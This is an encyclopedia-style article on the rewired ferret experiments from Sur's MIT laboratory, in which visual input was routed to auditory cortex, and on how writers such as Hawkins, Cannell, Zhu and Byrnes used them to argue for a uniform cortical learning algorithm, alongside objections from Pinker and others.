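# The rewired ferret experiments and the idea of a single cortical learning algorithm

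## What was done to the ferrets and what was found

In the rewired ferret experiments, published between 1988 and 2000, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT made the eyes of newborn ferrets connect to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The experiments address the old question of whether a region of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, becomes visual or auditory because of something built into it or because of the signals it receives as it grows. Some writers on artificial intelligence later took the results as support for cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs a similar algorithm.

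### The two pathways and the surgery

Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex by separate routes, both of which pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The retina sends its axons, the long fibres that carry nerve signals, mainly to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) of the thalamus and the superior colliculus in the midbrain. The LGN passes the signals on to the primary visual cortex (V1). Auditory signals travel up through the brainstem to the inferior colliculus, then to the medial geniculate nucleus (MGN) of the thalamus, and then to the primary auditory cortex (A1).

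Ferrets suit this work for two reasons, set out in Angelucci's doctoral thesis, *Experimental Retinal Projections to The Ferret Auditory Thalamus* (1996), which Sur supervised. Their visual system is much like the cat's and better developed than a rodent's. Their gestation also lasts only about 41 days, compared with 63 in cats, so a newborn ferret's brain is far less mature than a newborn kitten's. At that age, the axons running from the thalamus towards the cortex are still just beneath it. A surgeon can therefore change what the cortex will receive before it has received any input from the thalamus.

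The operation relies on a pattern that the neuroscientist Gerald Schneider described in hamsters in 1973. A growing axon will settle in a foreign part of the brain if it has lost some of its usual target and finds vacant space in the new one. To create both conditions in the 1988 version, Sur, Preston Garraghty and Anna Roe operated on ferrets on the day of birth. They cut the brachium of the inferior colliculus, the bundle of fibres that brings auditory signals to the MGN, which left the MGN largely without input. They also reduced the retina's two normal targets by removing the superior colliculus and damaging the visual cortex, which indirectly reduced the LGN. Some retinal axons then grew into the vacated MGN. Angelucci later found that removing more of the MGN's inputs produced a larger retinal projection.

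After the operation, the MGN still sends its axons to A1, as in any ferret, but those axons now carry signals that began in the eye. In *Cortical Development*, an encyclopedia article looking back on the work, Sur (2015) emphasizes that the physical connection from thalamus to cortex is the same and only the pattern of electrical activity travelling along it differs. Angelucci's preliminary tracing of those connections was consistent with this, since in rewired animals they fanned out across the auditory cortex much as they do in normal ones.

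Two side effects of the surgery affect how the results can be interpreted. The retinal axons that enter the MGN come almost entirely from W cells, which have small bodies and slow axons, whereas V1 gets its main input from X and Y cells. Rewired A1 therefore receives a different and probably poorer sample of the retina's output, so its shortcomings relative to V1 may not be due to the cortex. Removing the superior colliculus also sends some retinal axons into another thalamic nucleus, the lateral posterior nucleus, so the MGN may not be the only new visual route in these animals.

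### Why the pattern of activity mattered

Neurobiologists already knew that the developing visual cortex needs electrical activity, but they disputed whether that activity is permissive or instructive. Permissive activity only allows a circuit to form, as water allows a plant to grow without determining its shape. Instructive activity determines what form the circuit takes.

Most experiments before the ferret work could not separate the two accounts, because they changed the amount of activity but not its pattern. Closing an animal's eyelid or silencing its retina with a drug reduces the signal overall. If the cortex then develops badly, either account can explain it. Only a few manipulations change the pattern while leaving plenty of activity. Sur's article lists artificial squint, in which the two eyes no longer send matching signals, and rearing kittens among stripes of a single orientation,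 which enlarges the area of cortex devoted to that orientation. Rewiring is a more drastic manipulation of this kind.

However, other evidence had led many researchers to conclude that V1's map of line orientations rests on an inborn scaffold of connections. V1 also contains stripes of tissue that each serve one eye, and Justin Crowley and Lawrence Katz had reported that these stripes appear in ferrets even without the eyes. Other groups had closed one eye of an animal after its orientation map had formed, which disrupted the map for that eye, and found that the same map returned when they reversed the closure. Kittens whose eyes had never been open at the same time still developed matching maps for both. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, objected that most such manipulations begin after the map already exists, so they test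 what maintains the map rather than what creates it. Their own design sends patterned visual signals, from the start, into a cortex whose native wiring looks quite different from V1's. If V1's characteristic features then appear there, the signals must have helped shape them.

### From hamsters to single cells in A1

The first animals with rerouted vision were hamsters. Douglas Frost and Christine Métin reported in 1985 that they had used Schneider's method to direct retinal axons into the thalamic nucleus for touch. When the hamsters grew up, light evoked responses in the cortical areas that normally handle touch, which also contained a partly ordered map of the visual field. Light evoked no such responses in normal hamsters. The rerouted connections therefore worked, but a hamster's visual cortex is fairly simple, which limits what can be learned by comparing them with it.

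Sur, Garraghty and Roe applied the method to ferrets in 1988 and showed that cells in the MGN and in A1 responded both to electrical stimulation of the optic pathway and to light. Two years later, Roe and colleagues found an orderly, two-dimensional map of visual space in rewired A1. This was not an obvious result, because the auditory cortex normally maps the cochlea, the coiled organ of the inner ear, which is in effect a line running from low pitch to high, whereas the retina is a surface. Each point in the MGN also sends axons to a wide area of A1, and these areas overlap. Sur's explanation is that neighbouring points on the retina tend to be active together, and that the cortex strengthens the synapses (the contacts between nerve cells) whose activity coincides. A narrower and more orderly set of contacts then comes to dominate the broad set available.

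Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992), in *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, then recorded from individual cells in rewired A1 and compared them with cells in the V1 of normal ferrets. Cells in rewired A1 responded best to lines at a particular angle and to movement in a particular direction, and they were about as selective as cells in V1. Rewired A1 also had both of the classic kinds of V1 cell: simple cells, whose receptive field (the patch of the visual scene that drives the cell) divides into separate zones for light and dark, and complex cells, which respond to a suitable line anywhere in their field. The proportions of simple, complex and unoriented cells were very similar in the two areas.

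In other respects, rewired A1 did worse than V1. Its receptive fields were larger, and its cells responded less well to visual stimuli and took longer to react when the experimenters stimulated their inputs electrically.

The best evidence for where the similarity arises comes from comparing the MGN and A1 in the rewired animals. Cells in the MGN had round receptive fields with no preferred angle, and each responded to only one eye. Cells in A1, the next stage, had preferred angles and often responded to both eyes. Circuits in the auditory cortex, or on the way into it, therefore produced the orientation tuning from untuned thalamic signals, as also happens between the LGN and V1.

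### The orientation map

In V1, cells that prefer similar angles sit together in small domains, and the preferred angle changes gradually from one domain to the next. Domains for all the angles meet around points called pinwheels. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether rewired A1 would also have such a map, and what connections underlay it.

The team used 17 adult ferrets, of which six had undergone the surgery one day after birth and 11 were normal controls. In four of the rewired animals, they exposed A1 and photographed it while gratings of light and dark bars, at four or eight angles, drifted across a screen. Active cortex reflects slightly less light than resting cortex, so the photographs show which patches respond to which angle. They did the same for V1 in three normal ferrets. In two other normal ferrets, they tried to evoke a visual response from A1 and got none.

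Rewired A1 had an orientation map with pinwheels. The maps were stable over the four or five hours of a session and about as reproducible as V1's. When the researchers built each map twice from alternate blocks of trials, the two versions differed by about 8.5 degrees on average in both areas. The strength of tuning across the map was also practically identical. Recordings from single cells showed the same similarity in tuning across 42 cells in rewired A1, 48 in normal V1 and 31 in the anterior auditory field, a neighbouring area that also receives input from the auditory thalamus. Average firing rates were close to 14 spikes per second in all three areas.

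That last figure is a little hard to reconcile with the weak responses that Roe and colleagues had reported eight years earlier. The later team recorded at sites that imaging had already shown to be visually active, and the laboratory had learned from Angelucci's work how to bring more retinal axons into the MGN. Either could explain the change. A statistical test that finds no difference between a few dozen cells in each area does not prove that the areas are the same, though here the distributions overlapped almost completely.

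The layout of the map was another matter.

| | Normal V1 | Rewired A1 | Normal A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of orientation tuning | sharp | equally sharp | no visual response |
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | none |
| Orientation domains | small, regularly spaced | larger, less regular | none |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Size of those patches | smallest | intermediate | largest |
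| Regularity of the connections | highest | intermediate | lowest |

With a quarter as many pinwheels in the same area, the distance from one to the next is roughly double. The gap between 4.5 and 1.1 is many times larger than the variation among the animals in either group, so the small number of ferrets matters little here. To measure regularity, the researchers shifted each map against a copy of itself and calculated how well the two matched at each shift. A map whose domains recur at a fixed interval will match again when the shift equals that interval. V1's maps did so at about 0.75 millimetres, but the maps in rewired A1 showed much less of this repetition.

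Rewired A1 and V1 also responded differently to coarser patterns. When the experimenters switched to a grating with bars about twice as wide, responses fell by half in V1 (they tried this in one animal) and almost vanished in rewired A1.

The researchers then looked for an anatomical cause. Cells in the upper layers of the cortex send long horizontal connections to one another, and in V1 these tend to link domains that prefer the same angle. A tracer injected at one spot labels the cells that send axons there. In V1 the labelled cells formed many small, evenly spaced patches. In normal A1 they formed a broad band along the axis on which all cells respond to the same pitch. In rewired A1 they formed patches as numerous as V1's, but bigger and less evenly spaced, which fits the larger domains in the map. These patches also tended to fall on domains with the same preferred angle as the injection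 site, though less strongly than in V1 (a correlation of 0.62, against 0.73).

Sharma and colleagues also report that the whole field of connections in rewired A1 stretched across the pitch axis, as it would in V1, instead of along it. This is one of their less secure findings, because the length of the field varied a great deal between animals, and Angelucci had described the same connections in the 1996 thesis as more nearly symmetrical, with no consistent direction.

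The anatomy does establish that visual activity changed the wiring inside the auditory cortex, making it partly resemble V1's. Because the rewired cortex had sharply tuned cells in an untidy map, a cortex must be able to produce cells as selective as V1's without arranging them as V1 does. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which artificial stimulation of the optic nerve in ferrets left V1 with poorly tuned cells in a normal-looking map. They caution that the stimulation began late in development, when the map may already have been in place.

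### Did the ferrets see with it?

None of this shows how the animal perceived the signals. A traditional view in neurology holds that sensory pathways are "labeled lines", so activity in the auditory cortex should always produce a sensation of sound, whatever causes it. The web page of Sarah Pallas's laboratory at Georgia State University gives the example of pressing gently on a closed eyelid, which makes you see flashes because the brain treats any signal from the retina as light. If this view is right, a rewired ferret should hear light. Pallas began a behavioural test of the idea as a postdoctoral researcher with Sur, and Laurie von Melchner completed it. The results were published in *Nature* in April 2000, in the same issue as the orientation maps.

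Each half of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field, so von Melchner, Pallas and Sur could rewire one hemisphere, leave the other normal, and test them separately. They trained the ferrets to go to one side for a reward after a light and to the other side after a sound, showing the light only where the normal hemisphere would process it. Once a ferret had learned the rule, they showed a light in the part of the visual field served only by the rewired pathway. If the ferret still interpreted activity in the rewired auditory cortex as sound, it should have gone to the sound side.

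The ferrets went to the light side. The original surgery does not destroy every other visual route, so a ferret could have chosen correctly using what remained of its ordinary visual system, and that choice would not have been evidence about A1. To isolate the route through the MGN, the team later lesioned the visual thalamus of the rewired hemisphere, and the animals still responded to the light as light.

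A second experiment measured how well the ferrets could see with the rewired pathway. They could use it to tell apart gratings of different fineness, but their acuity was lower than with the normal pathway. Lower acuity would be expected from both the large receptive fields and an input made up of W cells.

In a commentary on the result that year, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard*, the neuroscientist Nicholas Swindale asked whether the quality of a sensation is an innate property of each cortical area or the outcome of "a general purpose learning algorithm" working on different inputs. The ferrets' behaviour favours the second answer, but the evidence is limited. Their choice between two rewards shows how they classed the stimulus, and their experience has to be inferred from that. It also doesn't show how much of the brain had changed. Sur's article raises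 the possibility that everything beyond the thalamus on the rewired side had become visual, including the structures that receive the auditory cortex's output.

In the same year, Frost, Maurice Ptito and colleagues, working independently and using a different task, reported that surgically created pathways of this kind allowed hamsters to tell visual patterns apart. Recordings that Ptito's group published in 2001 suggested that cells in the hamsters' rewired A1 resembled V1 cells even more closely than the ferrets' did. Some of the hamster cells responded to sound as well as to light.

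### How Sur's group described the result

Sur was enthusiastic but careful in public. In MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, Sur spoke of the brain's "tremendous potential" to go beyond what the genes lay down, but also said that input from the environment does not "write on a blank slate". Sur said the networks in rewired A1 had "less graceful organization" than those in V1. When Reuters asked what the work might mean for people who lose their visual cortex, Sur replied that other areas could take over its function "in principle, but not in practice", as quoted in BioProcess Online's *Ferrets Provide Information on Plasticity of the Developing Brain* (2000).

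The 2015 encyclopedia article makes this caution more specific by describing when genes and electrical activity act. Genes active in the early cortex mark out its broad areas before any axons arrive from the thalamus, and they help to attract the right axons. For a short time afterwards, the tissue can still take on the connections of a different region. Grafts of rat cortex taken twelve days after conception can adopt the connections of the region that receives them, but grafts taken only two days later tend to keep those of the region they came from. Sur suggests that electrical activity probably plays a permissive or nourishing role during this early stage. Its instructive role begins later, when the cortex is building the fine networks within each area, and continues into adult life as the basis of learning and memory. The ferret experiments belong mainly to that later stage. They changed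 the networks inside an area after earlier processes had already fixed its place in the brain and its connections with the thalamus.

The papers from 2000 also qualify their claims. Sharma and colleagues introduce their finding by saying that input activity has a significant instructive role "within limits", and conclude that early sensory activity can instruct the functional architecture of the cortex "to a significant extent". Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur use the same phrase when they claim that the inputs to a region of cortex instruct whether it is used for seeing or hearing.

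## The case that the cortex runs one learning algorithm

The idea that the whole cortex works in the same way is older than the ferret experiments. Writers on AI usually trace it to Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University. In 1957 he discovered that the cortex consists of vertical columns of cooperating nerve cells (National Academy of Sciences, 2024). In a 1978 essay, he proposed that these columns do the same kind of work in every part of the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex.

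### Mountcastle's proposal

Most columns have no visible border, so neuroscientists recognize them by their responses. All the cells in one column react to the same patch of skin or the same part of the retina, and the cells in the next column react to a different one. Jeff Hawkins is the engineer who invented the Palm Pilot, an early handheld computer, and later ran Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex to build AI. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he estimates that a typical column takes up one square millimetre of surface and is 2.5 millimetres deep, which gives a human about 150,000 of them.

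In Hawkins's retelling, Mountcastle argued that most of the brain evolved by adding new parts, each with its own design, on top of old ones, while the neocortex grew by copying one basic circuit many times. This is why a human's neocortex is much larger in area than a rat's but not much thicker. The circuit also looks similar from one area to the next. Mountcastle concluded that areas differ because of what they connect to, and that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". If this is right, working out what the circuit does in one area will teach scientists something about all of them.

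Mountcastle did not say what the circuit does. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* points out that the essay attributes only a similar "processing" function to the columns, and that Hawkins called this function an algorithm. The change of word matters for AI because an algorithm is a definite procedure that an engineer could copy into a computer. Mountcastle also distinguished the proposal from psychologist Karl Lashley's "equipotentiality", the older view that one part of the cortex can stand in for another after damage.

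### The inference from the ferrets

Anatomy alone makes a weak case for a shared algorithm, since two circuits can look alike under a microscope and still do different things. The ferret experiments, which began to appear ten years after Mountcastle's essay, added a test in which the tissue stays the same and the input changes. Together they suggest an argument that most of the writers below accept in some version:

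1. All areas of the neocortex have much the same layers, cell types and connections.
2. When experimenters sent visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, it developed visual functions.
3. An area's function therefore comes mainly from its input, together with a learning procedure that all areas share.
4. The neocortex does most of what people mean by intelligence, including perception, language and planning.
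5. Whoever finds the shared procedure will therefore have most of what is needed to build AGI, an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work.

Supporters infer a shared learning procedure because it would explain the anatomy and the ferret results more simply than a collection of separate mechanisms would, though it does not strictly follow from them. The conclusion about AGI also assumes that engineers can either do without the rest of the brain or replace it fairly easily. Hawkins and Steven Byrnes both believe in a uniform cortex but disagree with each other about this assumption.

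### Hawkins's version

Hawkins brought the ferrets into the argument in a popular book, *On Intelligence* (2004), which called Mountcastle's essay the Rosetta stone of neuroscience. The passage on the ferrets describes the surgery in a sentence or two and concludes that the animals see with tissue that normally processes sound. It does not mention their lower acuity or irregular orientation maps. The book then lists similar cases: rat visual cortex that processes touch after a transplant to the touch area, deaf adults who use auditory areas for vision, and people blind from birth who use visual areas to read Braille. Hawkins also mentions the area of the human cortex that responds to written letters. Writing is too recent for a special mechanism to have evolved for it, so that area must have acquired its function through experience.

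Hawkins concluded from all this that a cortical region's function depends largely on the information that flows into it during development, and that every region runs the same algorithm. Genes still determine which regions connect to which.

Hawkins argues that one algorithm could handle senses as different as sight, hearing and touch because the cortex receives only electrical spikes travelling along axons. These are the same kind of signal whichever sense organ sends them, though they form different patterns across many axons and over time. The patterns in hearing are spatial as well as temporal, because different places along the cochlea respond to different pitches, and those in vision are temporal as well as spatial, because the eyes jump about three times a second. A procedure that finds regularities in such patterns could therefore work on any sense. If so, an intelligent machine would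 not need human senses. Engineers could connect copies of the cortical algorithm in a hierarchy and let the system learn from any stream of data.

The book had some influence in AI. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng has said that Hawkins helped convince him, as a young professor, that a simple learning algorithm could reach artificial general intelligence if scaled up. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell credits the book with spreading the ferret result among AI researchers and thinks it probably helped prepare the way for deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks.

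By 2021 the ferrets no longer had a place in Hawkins's main list of evidence. *A Thousand Brains* gives four reasons to believe Mountcastle:

- The detailed circuits look alike everywhere.
- The human neocortex expanded within a few million years, which is probably too short a time for evolution to invent many complex new abilities but long enough to copy an existing circuit.
- Areas can change their function. The example is now congenital blindness, in which visual areas may take on roles in hearing or touch.
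- People can do things that evolution never selected for, such as programming computers.

Hawkins finds the last of these the most compelling. It is good evidence that the brain has some general way of learning, but weaker evidence that every region learns in the same way, because a cortex with several learning procedures might also be able to learn programming. Only the evidence about areas changing function, which includes the ferrets, bears directly on whether tissue in one region can do the work of another. The blindness example didn't require brain surgery, but nobody controlled what the visual cortex received in place of visual input.

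The later book also proposes what the algorithm is. In Hawkins's theory, each column learns its own models of objects by storing the locations of their features in a reference frame, which works like the grid lines on a map. The column uses these models to predict what it will sense next, and columns with different partial information settle on an answer by a kind of vote. Hawkins accepts that one algorithm could produce AGI but doubts that today's AI systems have the right one.

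### Cannell and Zhu: the ferrets as lead evidence

Cannell's article, published on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the ferrets a more prominent role. It contrasts evolved modularity, the view that the mind consists largely of innate mechanisms for particular tasks, with the view Cannell prefers, that the brain is a "universal learning machine". Such a machine starts with a prior (initial leanings towards some models of the world over others), a utility function that defines success, and a learning procedure. It acquires everything else from experience. In the brain's case, Cannell allows for innate reward machinery, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple built-in circuits.

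Cannell argues partly from the limited amount of information the genome can hold. Genes can specify every connection in a worm's brain, which has a few hundred neurons. Human V1 alone has about 200 million, so the genes must build it by repeating a simple pattern. Cannell sees no reason to think V1's initial design is more complex than that of any other region. This makes general learning a plausible strategy for evolution, but it does not show that the cortex uses it. For evidence that it does, Cannell turns to experiments.

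Cannell begins with the ferrets, citing the orientation maps from 2000 and concluding that "auditory cortex can become visual cortex, just by receiving visual data". Sharma and colleagues drew a much more qualified conclusion from the same maps. Cannell acknowledges that the rewired cortex works less well than normal visual cortex, and suggests that the crude and invasive surgery might be responsible. The anatomy gives this some support, since rewired A1 probably receives a poorer signal from the retina than V1 does.

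The other two cases come from people. Blind people can learn a simple form of vision from a device that turns a camera's image into a pattern of stimulation on the tongue. Some have also learned to echolocate, finding objects by making clicks and listening to the echoes, and their brain scans show activity in the visual cortex. Cannell thinks echolocation is especially informative because the brain must coordinate, with precise timing, the movements that produce the clicks and the areas that interpret the echoes. Cannell thinks this requires learning across much of the brain, not just local adjustments between neighbouring cells.

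In the discussion below the article, Cannell called the ferrets, tongue vision and echolocation together "decisive" against evolved modularity, at least for the cortex. Cannell had defined evolved modularity as the view that each region relies on complex innate circuitry for its own task, and agreed that the brain is not a pure universal learner. The evidence could therefore rule out this strict version of modularity while leaving room for a cortex with substantial innate biases.

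If Cannell is right, simple architectures with general learning algorithms would be a route to AGI, and Cannell suggests they may be the only viable one. Many of the errors that psychologists treat as built into human reasoning would also be failures to learn something better, so a person's education would matter more than the species' evolutionary past.

Alex Zhu's *How uniform is the neocortex?* (2020) acknowledges Cannell's influence and also lists the ferret experiments first among its evidence. Zhu finds results of this kind "pretty compelling", but explains how they could mislead. Stem cells start out alike, then follow different genetic programs depending on their location. The cortex might similarly inherit one program for visual data and another for auditory data, each triggered by the corresponding signals. Rewired A1 would then become visual because visual input had triggered the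 visual program, without any general learning algorithm.

The ferret experiments cannot exclude this by themselves, because they used visual signals, which ferret brains evolved to handle. Tongue vision and human echolocation are better tests of this, since brains are unlikely to have evolved a program for either. Zhu, however, was persuaded by deep learning. A single general method had matched or passed human performance at classifying images, synthesizing speech and playing Go, which showed that such powerful general learning algorithms exist. After that, Zhu thought it simplest to suppose that the cortex runs one too.

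Zhu treats the uniformity of the neocortex as one of the main variables in forecasting AGI, and suspects that experts disagree about timing partly because they disagree about how closely artificial networks resemble human intuition. Since 2009, Shane Legg, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, had been predicting that human-level AI would arrive in the 2020s. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who did not think deep learning was capable of real perception, expected human-level AI to take more than a century.

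### Byrnes and learning from scratch

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, came to the idea of cortical uniformity through Hawkins. *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years* (Byrnes, 2019) summarizes a podcast in which Hawkins explained the theory. Byrnes wrote that if the neocortex performs one type of computation, understanding it would explain everything from visual processing to Einstein's discovery of general relativity. He also recalled Hawkins mentioning an old experiment in which a scientist connected "a lemur's" optic nerve to a different part of the cortex and the animal could see, "or something like that". This is probably a garbled reference to the ferret experiments, which Hawkins had cited in 2004. The ferrets are not an important part of Byrnes's own case.

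Later in 2019 Byrnes set out a version of the hypothesis with two qualifications. First, the algorithm's hyperparameters, the settings fixed before it begins to learn, such as how quickly it changes, may differ between regions, as the density of some types of neuron does. Second, the genome probably supplies a rough wiring diagram of which regions connect to which. Byrnes predicted that visual cortex connected to the motor nerves could control movement, though not quite as well as motor cortex does. Rewired A1 fits that pattern. On this view, its shortcomings might have a different cause from the one Cannell proposed, because its learning algorithm may have settings tuned for sound, which better surgery would not change.

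Byrnes now mainly makes a broader claim. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes 2022, last revised in January 2026) proposes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs are of no use to the animal until it has learned something within the animal's lifetime. Other examples of learning from scratch are an artificial neural network that starts with random connection strengths and a blank flash drive, from which you can retrieve nothing useful until you have stored something on it. Byrnes includes the cortex, the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex involved in choosing actions) and the cerebellum at the back of the brain, but excludes the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which regulate basic functions and drives.

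Cortical uniformity supports Byrnes's larger claim that the cortex learns from scratch. The adult cortex sees, hears, plans and controls movement. If all its areas run a similar algorithm, something else must account for these different abilities. Learning can, because one learning algorithm will end up doing different things when given different data and training signals. Byrnes cannot see how else a uniform cortex could work. But learning from scratch does not require uniformity. A cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still learn from scratch by this definition, so evidence against uniformity would not refute the larger claim.

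Byrnes's case for uniformity rests partly on anatomy. Some older parts of the cortex have three layers instead of six, but there are fairly continuous gradations between the two types. Byrnes argues that two unrelated algorithms could not shade into each other like this. A program that sorts a list cannot change by small steps into one that solves logic puzzles and stay useful at every step, but a neural network can gradually gain or lose components and keep learning. The comparison is suggestive, but it works only if gradual changes in layering reflect gradual changes in what the tissue computes, which is partly what is in dispute.

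Another of Byrnes's arguments does not depend on uniformity. In the cerebellum, the hippocampus and many areas of the neocortex, large numbers of tiny granule cells mix incoming signals in many combinations. Byrnes thinks the fine details of this mixing are random. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify the connections of each one. If the mixing is random, the genome cannot specify in advance what each mixed signal means, so the cells that receive these signals can use them only by learning. Byrnes is unsure whether the mixing is random in vertebrates, although genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the equivalent connections.

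A mind whose cortex runs one learning algorithm is still not a blank slate. In Byrnes's account, the genes supply the cortex's rules for learning and for producing outputs, its large-scale wiring and its hyperparameters. They also supply a brainstem and hypothalamus that work from birth. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the animal run. Learning can also serve an innate preference. Byrnes imagines a bird born able to judge a good song but not to sing one. It learns by trial and error to produce the song it already prefers, so its singing is both learned and instinctive.

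### What would follow for AGI

The idea most directly affects estimates of how long it might take to build AGI by imitating the brain. A trained neural network is extremely complicated, but a comparatively simple learning algorithm produces that complexity, so nobody has to design it. Byrnes argues that the same is true of the cortex, so engineers need to understand its learning algorithm, not the contents of an adult brain. Byrnes also expects that algorithm to be fairly simple. Human brains invented quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing our ancestors faced, and an algorithm that can do this must rely on very general regularities, such as that things are often made of other things.

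This reasoning implies a shorter task but does not give a date for completing it. Byrnes reported that Hawkins, in the 2019 podcast, thought machines with human-like intelligence were possible in less than 20 years if AI researchers adopted the right framework. Byrnes thinks scientists might understand the learning parts of the brain within five years, or might take a hundred. If the cortex is uniform, there would be fewer algorithms to discover, which would limit the difficulty, but Byrnes says the argument does not depend on uniformity.

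Hawkins and Byrnes differ more sharply over what else an AGI would need. Hawkins holds that the neocortex produces intelligence while older parts of the brain produce drives such as hunger and fear. A machine with only the cortical algorithm would lack those drives, and Hawkins considers machine intelligence benign in itself and thinks the danger lies in how people use it. Byrnes replies that a learning algorithm on its own has no reason to prefer making friends to being attacked by lions. Something else has to determine what counts as good, and Byrnes argues that in animals the "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does this.

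Learning from scratch makes the cortex flexible, but it also makes it difficult to give an AGI its goals. Suppose programmers want a machine to cure Alzheimer's disease. Its concept of Alzheimer's will be a pattern inside a huge, unlabelled structure that the machine built as it learned, and early in training the concept will not exist. Byrnes points out that the programmers therefore cannot write code that refers to it. Inspecting the structure might help, but they would have to interpret millions of entries, and the machine would keep changing them as it learned.

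A version of this problem arose in evolution. People feel shame in front of a colleague they admire, yet no gene can specify which neurons will come to represent "colleague". An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains Byrnes's proposed solution, a set of circuits called Thought Assessors. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning parts of the brain and learns to predict one particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as laughing or fleeing. Connections that improve the prediction persist, and the others weaken. A baby laughs when tickled because an innate circuit detects mild danger in a safe setting. As the child grows, the assessor for laughter learns which thoughts tend to precede that reaction, so an abstract joke can eventually trigger it. Animal experiments have identified some of the circuits for the innate reactions, but the essay describes the Thought Assessors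 as far from validated in detail.

For AI safety, the hope is that engineers could use a similar arrangement to give a brain-like AGI prosocial motives. That depends on whether AGI will be brain-like. Byrnes expects it will be, because he thinks large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not scale to true general intelligence. The Asterisk essay concedes that if they do scale, Byrnes's model of the brain would be of little use for making AI safe.

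## The case that the experiments do not show this

The main rival to a general-purpose cortex is evolved modularity. Its supporters tend to claim less about individual regions of the cortex than Cannell's definition suggests, and more about the mind as a whole. The psychologist Steven Pinker holds in *The Blank Slate* (2002) that people are born with emotions, drives and faculties for reasoning and communicating, which natural selection shaped and which owe some of their basic design to the genome. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby apply the idea to social abilities such as forming coalitions and avoiding incest. Dean, Corrado and Shlens explain in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (2012) that modules of this kind are better defined by the problems they solve than by the inputs they receive.

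A module in this sense does not need its own patch of cortex. Pinker expects an innate ability to depend on a network of areas, some outside the cortex, and thinks the network's location could vary somewhat between people. Showing that A1 can process visual signals therefore does not refute his view. His underlying argument is that a brain cannot learn its goals from the environment. The same human speech is a signal to flee for one species, a new sound to imitate for another, and a sentence to analyse for a third.

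### One early stage of a large system

Some commentators on the ferret experiments assumed that the mind is built from sensory experience, so that if input can reshape the primary sensory areas, it can reshape everything else even more. Pinker replies that V1 is only one of at least fifty areas that process visual information in the primate brain, and that only about a third of the possible connections between these areas exist. Even if input determined everything inside V1, scientists would still have to explain the other areas and the plan that connects them. He thinks the genes almost certainly specify much of that plan. The primary areas may also depend on input more than the rest of the brain does, because they have to match sense organs that are still growing.

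He adds that a wiring method that suits vision may not work elsewhere. Strengthening the connections between cells that fire together can produce an orderly map of the retina, but smells arrive at the brain with no such spatial order. The olfactory system instead uses about a thousand genes, each making a protein that is both a receptor in the nose and a guide for the axon that carries that receptor's signal. This shows that brains have more than one way of wiring themselves, but these axons end in the olfactory bulb, which is not part of the neocortex.

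Byrnes can accept most of this, because his version of cortical uniformity already includes an innate plan for which regions connect to which. Fifty visual areas could all run the same algorithm but have different connections. The objection still holds against Hawkins and Cannell's use of the ferrets, because an experiment on one primary area is weak evidence about the many areas that come after it.

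Pinker also points out that most proposals in evolutionary psychology concern drives such as fear, sex and aggression, whose circuits lie largely beneath the cortex. Byrnes agrees, and the point is compatible with a uniform cortex. But it suggests that a cortical algorithm would not be enough for AGI, as Byrnes argued against Hawkins.

### What the rewired cortex was doing

Pinker's most direct reply to the ferret experiments is that the rewired cortex did much the same thing it would have done anyway. He quotes a suggestion from Sur's own group that sensory cortex performs "certain stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". Pitch in hearing is rather like position in vision, so a cell that would normally detect a rising or falling tone might detect a slanted line when its signals come from the eye.

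The map of the visual field in rewired A1 supports the idea that the auditory cortex kept some of its own organization. The map was much more precise from left to right than from top to bottom. The left-right dimension ran along the axis that normally represents pitch, where inputs are arranged in a strict order. The up-down dimension ran across that axis, where a normal ferret's A1 receives many inputs for the same pitch.

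Pinker goes too far, however, in writing that the new input changed only the strength of synapses, not the wiring. This may be true of the route from the thalamus to A1, but Sharma and colleagues found that the long horizontal connections within A1 had formed a new pattern. The idea of stereotypical operations is also not clearly an argument against Mountcastle. If A1 and V1 perform the same operations on whatever signals reach them, cortical uniformity is right about those two areas. The remaining dispute is over how general the operations are and whether the rest of the cortex shares them.

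Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue similarly in *Against cortical reorganisation* that no area of cortex ever acquires a truly new kind of computation, even early in life, and that the ferrets only appear to be an exception. They accept that the animals used rewired A1 to see, because destroying it left them unable to respond correctly to light on that side but did not impair their responses to sound. However, they describe the task as signal detection, a generic computation that A1 could already perform, and note that it did not test whether the animals used A1's orientation tuning. That is true of the light-or-sound task, but the ferrets also learned to distinguish gratings by their fineness, and Frost and Ptito's hamsters could tell visual patterns apart. Both require more than detecting a signal.

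Pinker also suggests how A1 could have become visual without learning. Every brain cell contains the whole genome, and patterns of activity can switch genes on. Visual signals might therefore trigger the construction of an innately specified visual circuit wherever they arrive. The input would determine where the circuit is built but not its design. Zhu makes the same point almost two decades later with a comparison to stem cells.

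Development can depend on activity without depending on experience of the world. The ball of the thigh bone and the socket of the hip grind each other into shape as a baby kicks in the womb, and an animal paralysed during development grows deformed joints. In cats, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes work. Pinker describes these waves as a test pattern that the brain uses to finish wiring itself.

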